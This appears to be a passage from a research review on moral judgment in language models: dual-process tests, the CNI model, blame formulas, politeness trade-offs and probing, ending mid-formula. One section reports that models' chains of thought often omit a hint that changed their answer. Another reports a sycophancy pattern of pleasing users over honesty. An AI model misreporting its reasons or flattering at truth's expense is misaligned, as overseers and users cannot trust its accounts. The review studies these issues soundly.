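Thinking could change a model's reasons even when its verdict stays the same. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 dilemmas like those of the Moral Machine, each a choice between two people or groups, such as a boy and an elderly man. In one condition the models reasoned step by step before choosing, and in the other they chose first and explained afterwards.

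From about 100 answers, the researchers drew up a list of 16 reasons and classed half of them as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives or the person with the most years left. They classed the other half as deontological, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the reasons in each answer and agreed fairly well with human labels. The measure was

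gap = share of consequentialist reasons − share of deontological reasons

An answer that mentions equality, vulnerable people and the number of lives scores 1/3 − 2/3, or about −0.33. Samway and colleagues found that the models gave more deontological reasons before choosing and more consequentialist ones afterwards.

This is roughly the reverse of what Greene's theory suggests. Greene has argued that people often construct deontological arguments to justify a judgment they have already reached through an emotional response. On that view, consequentialist reasons should dominate deliberation, and deontological reasons should dominate later explanations.

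But the pattern may have a simpler cause. "All lives are equal" is natural to write when weighing a boy against an elderly man, but it gives no reason to choose either. A model that has already chosen the boy has to justify that choice, and his longer remaining life is the easiest justification. The reasons could therefore differ between the two conditions even if the model made its choice in the same way in both. Counting only the reasons that favor the chosen side would test this.

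In every model, reasoning before the choice was more consequentialist when the two groups in the dilemma differed in size. This difference was larger in more capable models, but capability had no clear relation to the gap over all dilemmas (r = −0.23, p = 0.22). More capable models seem to fit their reasons to the dilemma rather than become more utilitarian by deliberating.

### Several copies of a model in discussion

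Discussion is another way to slow judgment. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate the acceptability of harmful acts from 1 to 7, either alone or in groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups discussed each dilemma for six rounds, trying to reach a shared judgment. Each copy then gave a final rating in private.

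In personal dilemmas, groups of models rated harm for the greater good as more acceptable than single models did. The effect was 0.594 in log odds, meaning the odds of a rating above any given point were 1.8 times as high for groups. If a single model rated the push at 5 or higher 30% of the time, a group would do so about 44% of the time. Ratings of impersonal dilemmas did not change significantly. All six models shifted in the same direction, with the largest effect in Gemma 3 (1.65), though GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. Groups of three did not shift more than pairs.

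The model groups' shift toward utilitarian judgments is the closest any of these experiments comes to the predicted pattern, because it appears only where emotion and outcomes are supposed to conflict. Human groups also become more utilitarian. Earlier work attributed the human shift to greater sensitivity to consequences, but Keshmirian and colleagues found that the model groups instead gave less weight to moral norms or became more impartial between strangers and people close to them.

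The groups also write much more than a copy answering alone, each copy reads the others' arguments, and the instructions push them towards consensus. A copy that reads a good argument for the sacrifice may repeat it, so the argument could spread over the six rounds. Having a single copy reconsider its own answer for six rounds would separate the effect of discussion from that of length. If its ratings rose as much as a group's, the other copies would not be needed to explain the result.

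### Vivid suffering, disgust and anger

Dual-process theory also makes predictions about emotion. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would do some good, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then added one of three details: an explicit statement of the benefit, a vivid description of suffering such as "terrified screams", or a close relationship, such as making the hostages the agent's family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

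Stating the benefit had the largest average effect on the models, followed by suffering and then relationships. The order was reversed in 132 people who judged 20 of the dilemmas. Relationships raised their willingness to break the rule by 12.2 points, suffering by 10.5 and the stated benefit by 8.3. Sauter and Schirmer offer a dual-process explanation, as they had told participants to follow their first intuition. But the confidence intervals for the three human effects overlap widely, so the order may be due to chance.

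These descriptions also don't test the emotion at the center of Greene's theory, which is the aversion to pushing the man. The screams come from the people whom the harmful act would save, so sympathy for them favors the utilitarian choice. The screams also suggest that the harm to be prevented is severe, and a model could respond to that information without anything like an emotional process.

A smaller test in the same study is more useful because it varies both the three details and whether thinking is on. If thinking strengthens a process that compares outcomes, the stated benefit should matter more with thinking on, and suffering and relationships should matter less. The table shows how many percentage points each detail added to the probability of breaking the rule.

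| | Stated benefit | Suffering | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, thinking off | 5.3 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.1, thinking on | 6.2 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 17.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 11.6 | 6.3 | 5.1 |

With thinking, GPT-5.1 changed in all three predicted directions, but by at most 1.4 points. Qwen3-8B's results contradict the prediction, because thinking reduced the effect of the stated benefit by 5.9 points, far more than it reduced the other effects. For dilemmas without added detail, thinking raised the probability of breaking the rule by at most 1.6 points in either model.

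*Sparks of Rationality* tried to induce the emotion in the models themselves, either by prompting them to simulate a feeling or by adding a vector associated with the emotion to their internal activations as they wrote. Induced disgust raised ratings of wrongness and deserved punishment for stories such as one about a man who cooks and eats his dog after a car kills it. The models still condemned acts more when they rated them as more harmful, so disgust mostly shifted the ratings upwards.

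It is doubtful that a model reproduces a human effect when it condemns more after being told to feel disgusted. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled the human experiments and found a very small effect that might be due to publication bias. A smaller study had claimed that a bitter drink makes people's moral judgments harsher, but Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) found no sign of this when they repeated it in several laboratories. The model may instead be following a popular belief about disgust, or the published claim.

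Induced anger affected the models' judgments more when thinking was on, contrary to the usual view of deliberation as a check on emotion. In people, anger raises blame and punishment less when they know they will have to justify their judgments. When the researchers induced anger through the models' activations, switching thinking off weakened, removed or even reversed its effect on blame and punishment, depending on the model. When the prompt supplied an emotion, the models often explicitly treated it as a premise for the decision. Longer reasoning gives a model more room to work out how an angry person would answer, which is closer to role-playing than to being overcome by anger.

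### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

All these results are harder to interpret because, as Lin warned, a chain of thought may not accurately describe what produced the answer. Much of the computation inside the model's layers never appears as text, and training that rewards good final answers does little to make the chain of thought describe that computation accurately.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. If a model switched to the hinted option when the hint was added, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Otherwise, the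 models wrote reasoning that supported the new answer without mentioning the hint.

Those questions mostly had correct answers, and newer models may be more open about hints, but the same problem could easily arise with moral dilemmas. A model could reject the push because the story resembles a famous one and then write several paragraphs about the man's rights. Those paragraphs would count as deontological reasoning under Samway and colleagues' categories, even though the model had based its answer on the resemblance.

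The comparison of thinking modes found a related mismatch. It counted words typical of each ethical theory in the models' reasoning and checked whether the theory with the most such words was the one the model had named. The two matched 92% of the time in DeepSeek and Qwen, 58% in GPT-5.5 and 24% in Claude. Claude's figure rests on only 25 answers, because its short reasoning rarely used philosophical vocabulary. Some companies also release only summaries of the reasoning. The result is therefore better evidence of the limits of counting words than of Claude misreporting its reasons.

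### A second process or more text

None of these results establishes a dual-process signature. The group experiment comes closest, since only verdicts on personal dilemmas changed, but it compares a long exchange of arguments with a single answer. In the single-model comparisons, thinking changed few verdicts, and where the direction is known, the changes were inconsistent in direction or too small to matter. Anger had the opposite effect from the one expected if thinking restrained emotion.

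A simpler explanation, which doesn't require a separate emotional process for reasoning to override, fits most of the evidence. A chain of thought adds text to the context from which the model produces its answer, and that text can shift a verdict that was already close. Simple changes to the prompt can do the same, which is why instructing a model to follow a moral outlook changed Ding and colleagues' results much more than thinking did. The reasoning can still matter, because a model may work something out in the text that it could not have worked out in one step.

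A researcher could test the two explanations with new dilemmas in matched versions, one with a push and one with a lever. The model would answer either immediately, after its own reasoning, after an equally long passage of reasoning about an unrelated problem, or after inserted reasoning only about rights or only about outcomes. Dual-process theory predicts that the model's own reasoning will raise acceptance of the push more than acceptance of the lever, and that the unrelated passage will not. If verdicts in both versions instead follow the inserted reasoning, the content of the text is enough to explain the change.

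## Fitting models of human moral judgment to language model answers

Greene's theory predicts that more time will make people more willing to push the man off the footbridge, but not how much more willing. Some psychologists write their theories of moral judgment as formulas that make numerical predictions. Each formula has parameters, such as how often consequences determine an answer, and researchers estimate these from people's answers. By fitting the same formula to a language model's answers, researchers can test whether it describes the language model as well as it describes people, and whether the parameters are similar.

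### Three reasons not to push

Someone who refuses to push the man may be following a rule against killing, may care little about the five lives, or may be reluctant to act at all. Answers to the footbridge case don't show which reason applies, because pushing always breaks a rule and always saves more people than it kills. In *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas*, Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues (2017) therefore varied both the norm and the consequences. They analysed the answers with the CNI model, which has three parameters: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

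In one scenario, you are the president, and kidnappers will behead a journalist from your country unless your government pays a ransom. In two of the four versions, Congress has approved the payment and you can veto it, but a norm forbids this because the journalist would die. In the other two, you can approve the payment, and a norm requires this because it would save him. Within each pair, the kidnappers would spend the money on weapons that would kill many people in one version and on food for their families in the other. Paying the ransom has the better consequences only if they would buy food.

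The CNI model treats an answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the person chooses based on the consequences. Otherwise, they follow the norm with probability N. If they do neither, they choose inaction with probability I. The last column uses C = 0.2, N = 0.5 and I = 0.8.

| Version | Probability of inaction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act, benefits exceed costs | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.72 |
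| Forbidden act, costs exceed benefits | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.92 |
| Required act, benefits exceed costs | (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.32 |
| Required act, costs exceed benefits | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.52 |

In the first row, the consequences favor acting, so inaction can come only from the norm (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40) or from the general preference (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32).

A researcher calculates C, N and I from the four probabilities. The second minus the first is C, or 0.2, and so is the fourth minus the third. The first minus the third is (1 − C)N, or 0.4, and dividing that by 1 − C, or 0.8, gives N = 0.5. Dividing the third by (1 − C)(1 − N), or 0.4, gives I = 0.8. Real answers are noisy, so software searches for the values of C, N and I that make the observed answers most probable.

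The results can change how we interpret an older finding. In one of the 2017 studies, cognitive load raised I from 0.46 to 0.55 but hardly changed C or N. If people under load reject a sacrifice more often, it may be because they are more reluctant to act. Dual-process theory would instead explain this by saying that load makes them worse at comparing outcomes.

### What the four probabilities leave open

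The model fits four probabilities with three parameters, which leaves one way to test it. Because both differences in the calculation equal C, the model predicts that consequences have the same effect on forbidden acts as on required ones. People's answers usually fit this prediction, with a significant misfit in only two of 23 published studies. But many other accounts of moral judgment would pass the same test.

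One of them is the same model with the order reversed, so that the norm comes first. It produces the same four probabilities with N = 0.4, C = 0.33 and I = 0.8, so the answers can't be used to tell which order is right. When the model's developers reanalyzed their own data with the order reversed, only three of 24 comparisons between groups changed in statistical significance. But the parameter values depend on the order, so a comparison between people and a language model has to use the same order for both.

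A more serious dispute concerns the stories. Baron and Goodwin, in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, object that the method needs many "perverse" answers, which go against both the norm and the better consequences, such as refusing to pay a ransom that would save the journalist and buy food. They argue that people give such answers when a story is unclear about which norm applies or which outcome is worse, so a difference in parameters may only reflect different readings of the story. The developers reply that they compare versions of a scenario, so a general lean toward one answer is not a problem. Results from the ransom scenario support the critics. In six of the eight original studies, answers to it did not depend on whether the norm forbade or required the act, perhaps because people also recognise a rule against paying kidnappers. The developers now advise researchers to leave this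 scenario out.

### Three language models

Applications of the CNI model to language models are rare. Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs' Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, gave three open models 12 scenarios in four versions each, including the ransom story, and asked whether the act was acceptable. These are the rates of "yes" and the estimated parameters when the prompt said that nobody could observe the decision:

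| | Forbidden, benefits exceed costs | Forbidden, costs exceed benefits | Required, benefits exceed costs | Required, costs exceed benefits | C | N | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 0% | 0% | 42% | 58% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Llama3-8B | 9% | 8% | 75% | 58% | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 58% | 75% | 92% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Wu and Deng conclude that all three models respond to norms and hardly at all to consequences. They tested no people, but two of the 2017 studies asked participants the same kind of question about fewer scenarios. In those two studies, participants' C was 0.20 and 0.23, their N was 0.39 and 0.32, and their I was 0.48 and 0.44. By this rough comparison, Qwen and Llama lean much further toward inaction than people do, and DeepSeek leans toward action.

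Oddly, Qwen and DeepSeek accepted required acts more often when the costs exceeded the benefits. The estimates of C don't show this because C is a probability, so its estimate can't fall below zero.

Each rate also represents only about 12 independent answers, although Wu and Deng collected 120. They asked each question ten times at temperature 0, and 11 of the 12 rates are whole numbers of twelfths, as they would be if a language model repeated its answer every time. The number of independent answers affects whether the CNI model fits. With C at zero, the CNI model predicts that Qwen will accept required acts 50% of the time in both versions, but the actual rates were 42% and 58%. That misfit would be significant with 120 independent answers per version (a test statistic of 6.7, against a threshold of 3.84) but well within chance with 12 (0.67). Wu and Deng report no test of fit.

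The parameter I is also hard to interpret, because "yes" always means accepting the act. Qwen's value of 1.00 could reflect omission bias or a bias toward the word "no". DeepSeek accepted forbidden acts with the worse consequences in 58% of cases, which looks more like a general tendency to say "yes" than a moral outlook.

### Blame as a calculation

The CNI model describes whether people accept an act. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define how much blame an agent deserves for an outcome. They compare the action a with an alternative a′:

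δ = max(0, P(outcome | a) − P(outcome | a′))

blameworthiness = δ × [K − max(0, cost of a′ − cost of a)] / K

The first line is how much more likely the action made the outcome. The second reduces the blame if the alternative would have cost the agent more. K is a constant larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less a cost reduces the blame. (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call it N, but N already has another meaning here.) If there are several alternatives, the formula uses the one that gives the highest blameworthiness.

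Suppose Mara's crates have a 30% chance of falling on Tom if she leaves them and a 5% chance if she straps them down. Strapping them down costs her 2 units of effort, and K is 10. Then δ is 0.25, and her blameworthiness is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Bob could save Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction makes Tom's death certain, so δ is 1, but if dying costs 9 units, his blameworthiness is only 0.1.

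The formula can cover negligence because the probabilities need not be the agent's own. If a doctor prescribes a dangerous drug because he was too lazy to read the warnings, the calculation can use the probability he would have assigned after reading them. The formula doesn't produce moral luck, because it uses only probabilities from before the act. It makes Hal and Peter, the two drunk drivers, equally blameworthy for risking a death. People's extra blame for Peter would have to come from his having caused one, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat separately.

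They define intention separately. Under the blameworthiness formula, someone who pulls the lever in the switch case is fully blameworthy for the one death, since δ is 1, yet most people approve of pulling it. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if they would not have acted if the action had no effect on that outcome. The bystander would still pull the lever if doing so had no effect on the man on the side track, so the man's death is unintended.

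To fit the formula to a language model, a researcher could write stories that state the probabilities and costs, collect the model's blame ratings and estimate K. If the ratings depended mainly on how terrible the outcome sounded, no value of K would fit them well.

### What if everyone did that?

The formula can assign almost no blame to any member of a group that causes harm. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, fish stocks collapse because too many fishermen fail to limit their catch. If each fisherman has good reason to expect the others to overfish, joining them changes almost nothing, so each one's blameworthiness is close to zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this disconcerting and suggest also judging the group as a single agent.

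Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, propose that people sometimes judge an act by asking what would happen if everybody did it. An act that is harmless when one person does it may then be wrong because it would be harmful if everyone in that position did it. They built a computational model of this reasoning, tested its numerical predictions on people and distinguished it from alternative models. MIT News reports that children as young as four can reason this way.

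Suppose a lake can support five fishermen who take as much as they like, and one fisherman starts to do so while the others hold back. His act does no harm, so δ for a collapse is zero. Universalization counts against him if 20 others would like to do the same, but not if only two would. This suggests a test for language models that changes only the number of people who would like to join him. Ratings based on the harm he actually does would stay the same.

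Researchers have also put theories like this into the prompt instead of fitting them to the answers. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) collected cases in which breaking a rule might be permissible. An invented example is skipping a queue to return a dropped wallet. Their method, MoralCoT, led a language model through reasoning steps based on theories from cognitive science before it predicted people's judgments. It beat seven existing language models by 6.2% on F1, a score that combines how many of a model's positive predictions are right with how many of the positive cases it finds. Jin and colleagues suggest that capturing the flexibility of human moral judgment may require modelling human reasoning. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since many current models reason before answering without such guidance. It also doesn't show that these particular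 steps were the right ones, because they weren't shown to beat an equally long set of steps based on a different theory.

### Describing a bad cake

The most developed example of the fitting method concerns politeness. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a formal model that Yoon and colleagues had developed for people. Politeness is close to moral judgment because it can involve a trade-off between honesty and kindness. But the task is to choose what a speaker would say, not to judge whether saying it is wrong.

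In a typical story, someone asks a speaker how their cake tasted, and the prompt gives the speaker's real opinion as one to five stars. The language model picks one of eight descriptions, four words and their negations, such as "not amazing". The formula gives each description u a probability that depends on three goals:

P(u) ∝ exp(α[ω_inf × information + ω_soc × kindness + ω_pre × image])

Information is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will infer the true rating. Kindness is the average rating the listener will infer. Image is how well the description conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The parameter φ sets that balance, from 0 (entirely kind) to 1 (entirely informative). The three ω values weight the goals, and α is how reliably the speaker picks the best description.

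In a simplified example, a speaker with no concern for image describes a one-star cake as either "terrible" or "not amazing." "Terrible" scores −0.22 on information and 1.2 on kindness, while "not amazing" scores −1.20 and 2.2. With α = 4 and equal weights of 0.5, the speaker says "terrible" 49% of the time. With weights of 0.8 for information and 0.2 for kindness, this rises to 91%. Fitting the model means inferring the weights from how often the speaker chooses each description.

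Murthy and colleagues compared language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with no reasoning, a little reasoning and a moderate amount. Compared with no reasoning, φ was 0.23 higher with a little and 0.21 higher with a moderate amount, so the models that reasoned projected a more informative image. But the versions without reasoning were different models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o compared with o4-mini, so other differences between the models could explain part of the increase.

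Instructions to be informative, kind or both shifted the language models' parameters in the expected directions, but by more than they shift people's. In people, φ was 0.49 with the informative goal and 0.37 with the kind one. When language models were told to make someone feel good, their weight on appearing kind became high, while their weights on information and on kindness itself were low. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern as a sign of sycophancy, the habit of pleasing users at the expense of truth. The change was largest between no reasoning and a little reasoning.

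Murthy and colleagues also tracked the parameters during preference training, using every combination of two models (a Qwen and a Llama), two preference datasets and two algorithms. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The dataset that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions led to a higher weight on information than the one that emphasises being helpful and harmless. The starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the algorithm, and Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama throughout. The researchers point to pretraining as a likely source of these lasting differences, but both models had already had instruction training, so the differences could have arisen then.

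### What a good fit means

A formula can fit a system's answers well even if the system doesn't compute that formula. For example, a program could ignore the content of every story and choose inaction with probability 0.72, 0.92, 0.32 or 0.52, depending on a label attached to each version. The CNI model would fit the program's answers perfectly and estimate its sensitivity to consequences at 0.2, although the program never considers consequences. A good fit to people's answers is limited in the same way. The CNI model's developers present it as a description of how answers depend on the stories and make no claim about the mental processes behind them.

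Even as descriptions, the parameters are useful only if the method can estimate them accurately. To test this with parameter recovery, a researcher picks parameter values, simulates answers from them, fits the formula to those answers and checks whether the estimates match the original values. For C = 0.2, N = 0.5 and I = 0.8, with 120 independent answers per version, about 95% of the estimates of C should fall between 0.13 and 0.27. With 12 per version, the range is roughly 0 to 0.43, and about one estimate in 20 would be zero. Wu and Deng's three values near zero are therefore some evidence that those language models are less sensitive to consequences than people, but much weaker evidence than 480 answers per model would suggest.

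Uniform answers also make I hard to estimate. If a language model follows the norm 95% of the time when consequences don't determine its answer, only the other 5% of those answers contain any information about I. If it always follows the norm in those cases, every value of I fits equally well. A researcher could then report a strong preference for inaction that the answers don't support.

The politeness model has more parameters that could compensate for one another, and Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that its complexity may make the estimates less reliable. They checked the model's predictions on answers left out of the fitting, where the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random parameters. This is a weak test, because random parameters can be far from any sensible speaker's. It also doesn't show whether quite different weights would have predicted the answers equally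 well.

A stricter test is to compare the formula with rivals. More parameters almost always improve the fit, so researchers use a score that penalises them, such as the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of independent answers, and L is the probability of the observed answers at the best parameter values. A lower score is better. For Qwen and DeepSeek, C is zero, so a formula without it fits equally well and scores ln(48), or about 3.9 points, lower if each of the 48 stories counts as one answer.

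When the CNI model is fitted to a language model's answers, the most useful alternative to compare it with would be a model that no psychologist would propose for people. It might predict "no" from the number of words in the story that refer to death and a fixed bias toward one answer. If it predicted answers to new stories as well as the CNI model did, the estimates of C and N would be poor evidence that the language model was responding to consequences or norms.

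## Whether models that reach human verdicts reason as people do

When a model's verdicts match people's, the match doesn't show how the model reached them, so comparing their reasoning requires measuring something besides the final verdict.

### What a system computes and how

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a system that processes information. The computational level is what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level is the steps and representations it uses, and the implementational level is the physical parts that carry out the steps. Two cash registers that add prices correctly, one in decimal and the other in binary, compute the same thing by different algorithms.

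Different algorithms can also produce people's invented ratings of Mara's story. An intention-first procedure starts at 1.5 if Mara believes the stack is safe and adds 2.0 if Tom is injured. If she wants the stack to fall on him, it starts at 5.0 and adds 1.0 if he is injured. An injury-first procedure starts at 1.5 if Tom is unhurt and adds 3.5 if Mara wanted to hurt him. If his arm is broken, it starts at 3.5 and adds 2.5 if she wanted to hurt him. Both procedures produce the same four ratings, 1.5, 3.5, 5.0 and 6.0. But if stopped after the first step, the intention-first procedure would rate the accident at 1.5 and the injury-first procedure would rate it at 3.5. Researchers can try to interrupt a person with time pressure, and they can change a model's internal numbers partway through the computation.

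"Reasoning the same way" could therefore mean three things. A model might respond to the same features of a story as people do, and to the same degree. Its judgments might be linked as people's are, so that an agent who seems spiteful also seems less trustworthy. Or it might go through the same internal steps. The first two are patterns in the model's answers, though they are harder to match than a single verdict, and only the third concerns the algorithm that produces those answers.

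### Competence and imitation

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities propose a related standard. They distinguish moral performance, giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving those answers because of morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a philosopher on the team, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand."

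Haas and colleagues' roadmap describes the "facsimile problem". As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, evaluators find it hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) raises the stronger worry that models imitate the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Haas and colleagues recommend new questions designed so that a model can't succeed by guessing what the evaluator wants to hear.

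They also recommend changing both relevant and irrelevant details of the same question. In one of their examples, reported by UAB Reporter, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but is usually acceptable when planning a surprise party. A competent model's answer should change if the lie is for a surprise party, but not if the day changes from Monday to Tuesday. Because moral norms vary between cultures, the team also suggests that evaluations may need to be culturally specific.

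Competence in this sense differs from reasoning as people do. A model that blamed Hal and Peter equally because both drove drunk would fail to reproduce the human moral luck effect, but someone who thinks luck is morally irrelevant would call it the more competent judge.

Models seem to find morally relevant features more easily when those features are obvious in the story. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) scored answers on whether they identified the relevant features, weighed them, gave moral reasons, reached a coherent judgment and noticed missing information. Several models did better than lay people on standard vignettes but worse when the researchers hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) disputes pessimistic findings about models' moral reasoning and points to bias in the human scoring.

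A model can also agree with people about a dilemma but respond differently from them when a detail changes. Sauter and Schirmer compared models with people on both the initial judgments and the shifts, using 20 dilemmas. GPT-4o-mini put 65% of the unmodified dilemmas in the same category as people did, while OpenHermes, a small open model, did so for only 35%. Yet OpenHermes's shifts correlated more strongly with people's than GPT-4o-mini's did when the researchers stated a benefit (0.52 compared with 0.40) or described suffering (0.61 compared with 0.50).

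These correlations are very uncertain. If the 132 participants were spread evenly over the four versions of each dilemma, each version had 33 answers. The standard error of people's shift on one dilemma could then reach 12 percentage points, about as large as the average shift. Even a model that shifted exactly as people do would probably show a correlation well below 1, so we can't tell from these correlations how closely either model follows people.

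### The physician who reports fraud

Wu and Dreher tested whether models match people as closely on related judgments as on verdicts. In their story, a physician bills a health insurer for services that nobody provided. A colleague finds out and either stays silent or tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper. Respondents rate the colleague from 1 to 6 on 16 character traits, such as honesty and loyalty, and on 12 possible motives. There are three motives each for duty, helping others, self-interest and hostility, such as wanting to humiliate someone.

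Brotzeller and colleagues collected the human ratings in an earlier study. In one sample, 125 people read the story as a recent event in their own team. In the other, 742 people read that they had heard about it some time afterwards. Wu and Dreher gave both versions to five models and collected 200 answers for each ending from personas that resembled the human samples in age, gender and student status.

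In the first-hand version, the models' average character ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. But each correlation uses only four averages, one per ending, and can hide an important difference. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.92, although it rated Dr Bauer's character almost the same for silence (4.09) and for going to the newspaper (4.08), while people rated it 0.68 points higher for going to the newspaper. The five models scored between 0.943 and 0.956 on another measure of similarity, calculated over all the motive and character averages, but a program that answered 3.5 to everything would have scored 0.964.

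The table shows how the first-hand ratings changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud in any of the three ways instead of staying silent.

| | People | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | −0.01 | 0.65 | 1.74 | 2.15 | 2.60 | 3.52 |
| Hostility | 0.66 | 0.26 | −0.20 | 0.49 | −0.15 | −0.38 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −0.31 | −1.06 | −2.76 | −0.73 | −3.07 |
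| Duty | 2.55 | 0.62 | 1.74 | 4.95 | 3.62 | 3.93 |
| Character | 1.23 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 2.21 | 2.27 | 2.61 |

Like people, every model rated reporting as a sign of better character and a stronger sense of duty. Every model also rated it as a sign of wanting to help others, which people on average did not. The average change in people's ratings of helping was −0.01, which combines small rises for telling the compliance department (0.14) or the authorities (0.29) with a fall for telling the newspaper (−0.44). Averaging doesn't explain the gap, because the models' ratings of helping rose by 1.50 to 3.58 points for telling the compliance department alone.

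The rise in people's hostility ratings came almost entirely from the newspaper ending, which they rated 1.62 points higher than silence. Gemini's and Llama's ratings also rose when someone went to the press (by 1.12 and 1.08 points), while the other three models' ratings changed by less than 0.2 points. In the second-hand version, people's increase grew slightly but Llama's shrank to 0.20, so Gemini was the only model whose ratings reflected people's suspicion of going to the press in both versions.

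Wu and Dreher say that rescaling the models' ratings, which can correct exaggeration, would not remove most of these differences. Different background beliefs could explain some of them. If models assume that insurance fraud harms patients, they will see reporting it as helpful, and a person with the same belief might reason the same way. Another possible explanation is that models give someone who did the right thing high ratings for every good motive. Stating in the story who loses money from the fraud would help distinguish these explanations.

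### How motives go with character

The team also tested whether motive ratings were related to character ratings in models as they were in people. They used a regression, which estimates how much the character rating changes with one motive when the other motives and the ending stay the same. In people, each extra point of hostility went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. In most models, the change was between −0.07 and 0.01 points, and four of the five models differed significantly from people.

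Gemini was the exception (p = 0.051), and its result is hard to interpret. Its duty ratings did not vary in two of the endings, and leaving those endings out raised the p-value to 0.714. Yet the supplement lists the difference as significant in all 300 smaller samples the researchers drew from the same data.

The link could be weaker in the models because they seldom described Dr Bauer as hostile, rather than because they ignore hostility. Their average hostility rating was below 2 in 37 of the 40 combinations of model, ending and version. If people mark someone down only for strong hostility, a model with the same tendency would show little sign of it in these data. Wu and Dreher acknowledge that such restricted ranges, and the many duty ratings at the top of the scale, can affect the estimates. A researcher could avoid the problem by stating in some versions that Dr Bauer wants to ruin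 Dr Schmitt, then comparing how far the character ratings fall in people and models.

Each respondent gave all 28 ratings together, so the regression can't show whether opinions about motives led to opinions about character, whether the reverse happened, or whether a general impression of Dr Bauer produced both. The researchers make no claim about internal processing in people or models. They did not preregister the analysis, and they used a single story, in English.

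People in the second-hand sample rated duty 0.34 points lower than people in the other sample, but no model's rating changed by more than 0.07 with the corresponding change in story and personas. The difference between the human samples may not come from hearing about the event second-hand, because the samples also differed in age, recruitment and the share of students.

Other studies find mismatches between judgments that usually go together. In the stories about kidney patients, Hosseini and colleagues found that models rated responsibility much as people did but were less willing to say the patient was at fault, a distinction people did not make to a comparable degree. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which compares advice on real dilemmas, reports that models often mention the same values as people but rely on a narrower set of them. However, one model would probably mention fewer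 values than a crowd in any case, as one person would.

### Looking for intention and duty inside a model

Some theories of blame do specify steps. In the path model of Malle and colleagues (2014), people first consider whether someone caused an event and then whether that person did so intentionally. If so, they consider the person's reasons. Otherwise, they consider whether the person had a duty to prevent the event and could have done so.

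Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, used this theory and two similar ones to look inside language models. They first wrote and adapted stories with 7,639 questions about how responsible or blameworthy someone is. The possible answers were "no", "low", "medium" and "high". In one story, a general orders a strike during an artillery exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader knows that workers are cleaning one of the buildings and chooses it. The general does not know about the workers. Two psychologists judged every case, and the team kept only the questions on which the psychologists agreed. The best of 32 models, Grok 4.3, matched 58% of these judgments.

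The stories also have labels for five features: whether the person acted deliberately, acted freely, knew or should have known what would happen, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. "Deliberately" refers only to the act, so a hunter who aims at a bird and hits his partner still counts as acting deliberately.

For five small open models, Yu and colleagues recorded the internal state just before the model gave its answer. They then trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict each feature from that state:

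p = σ(w · z + b)

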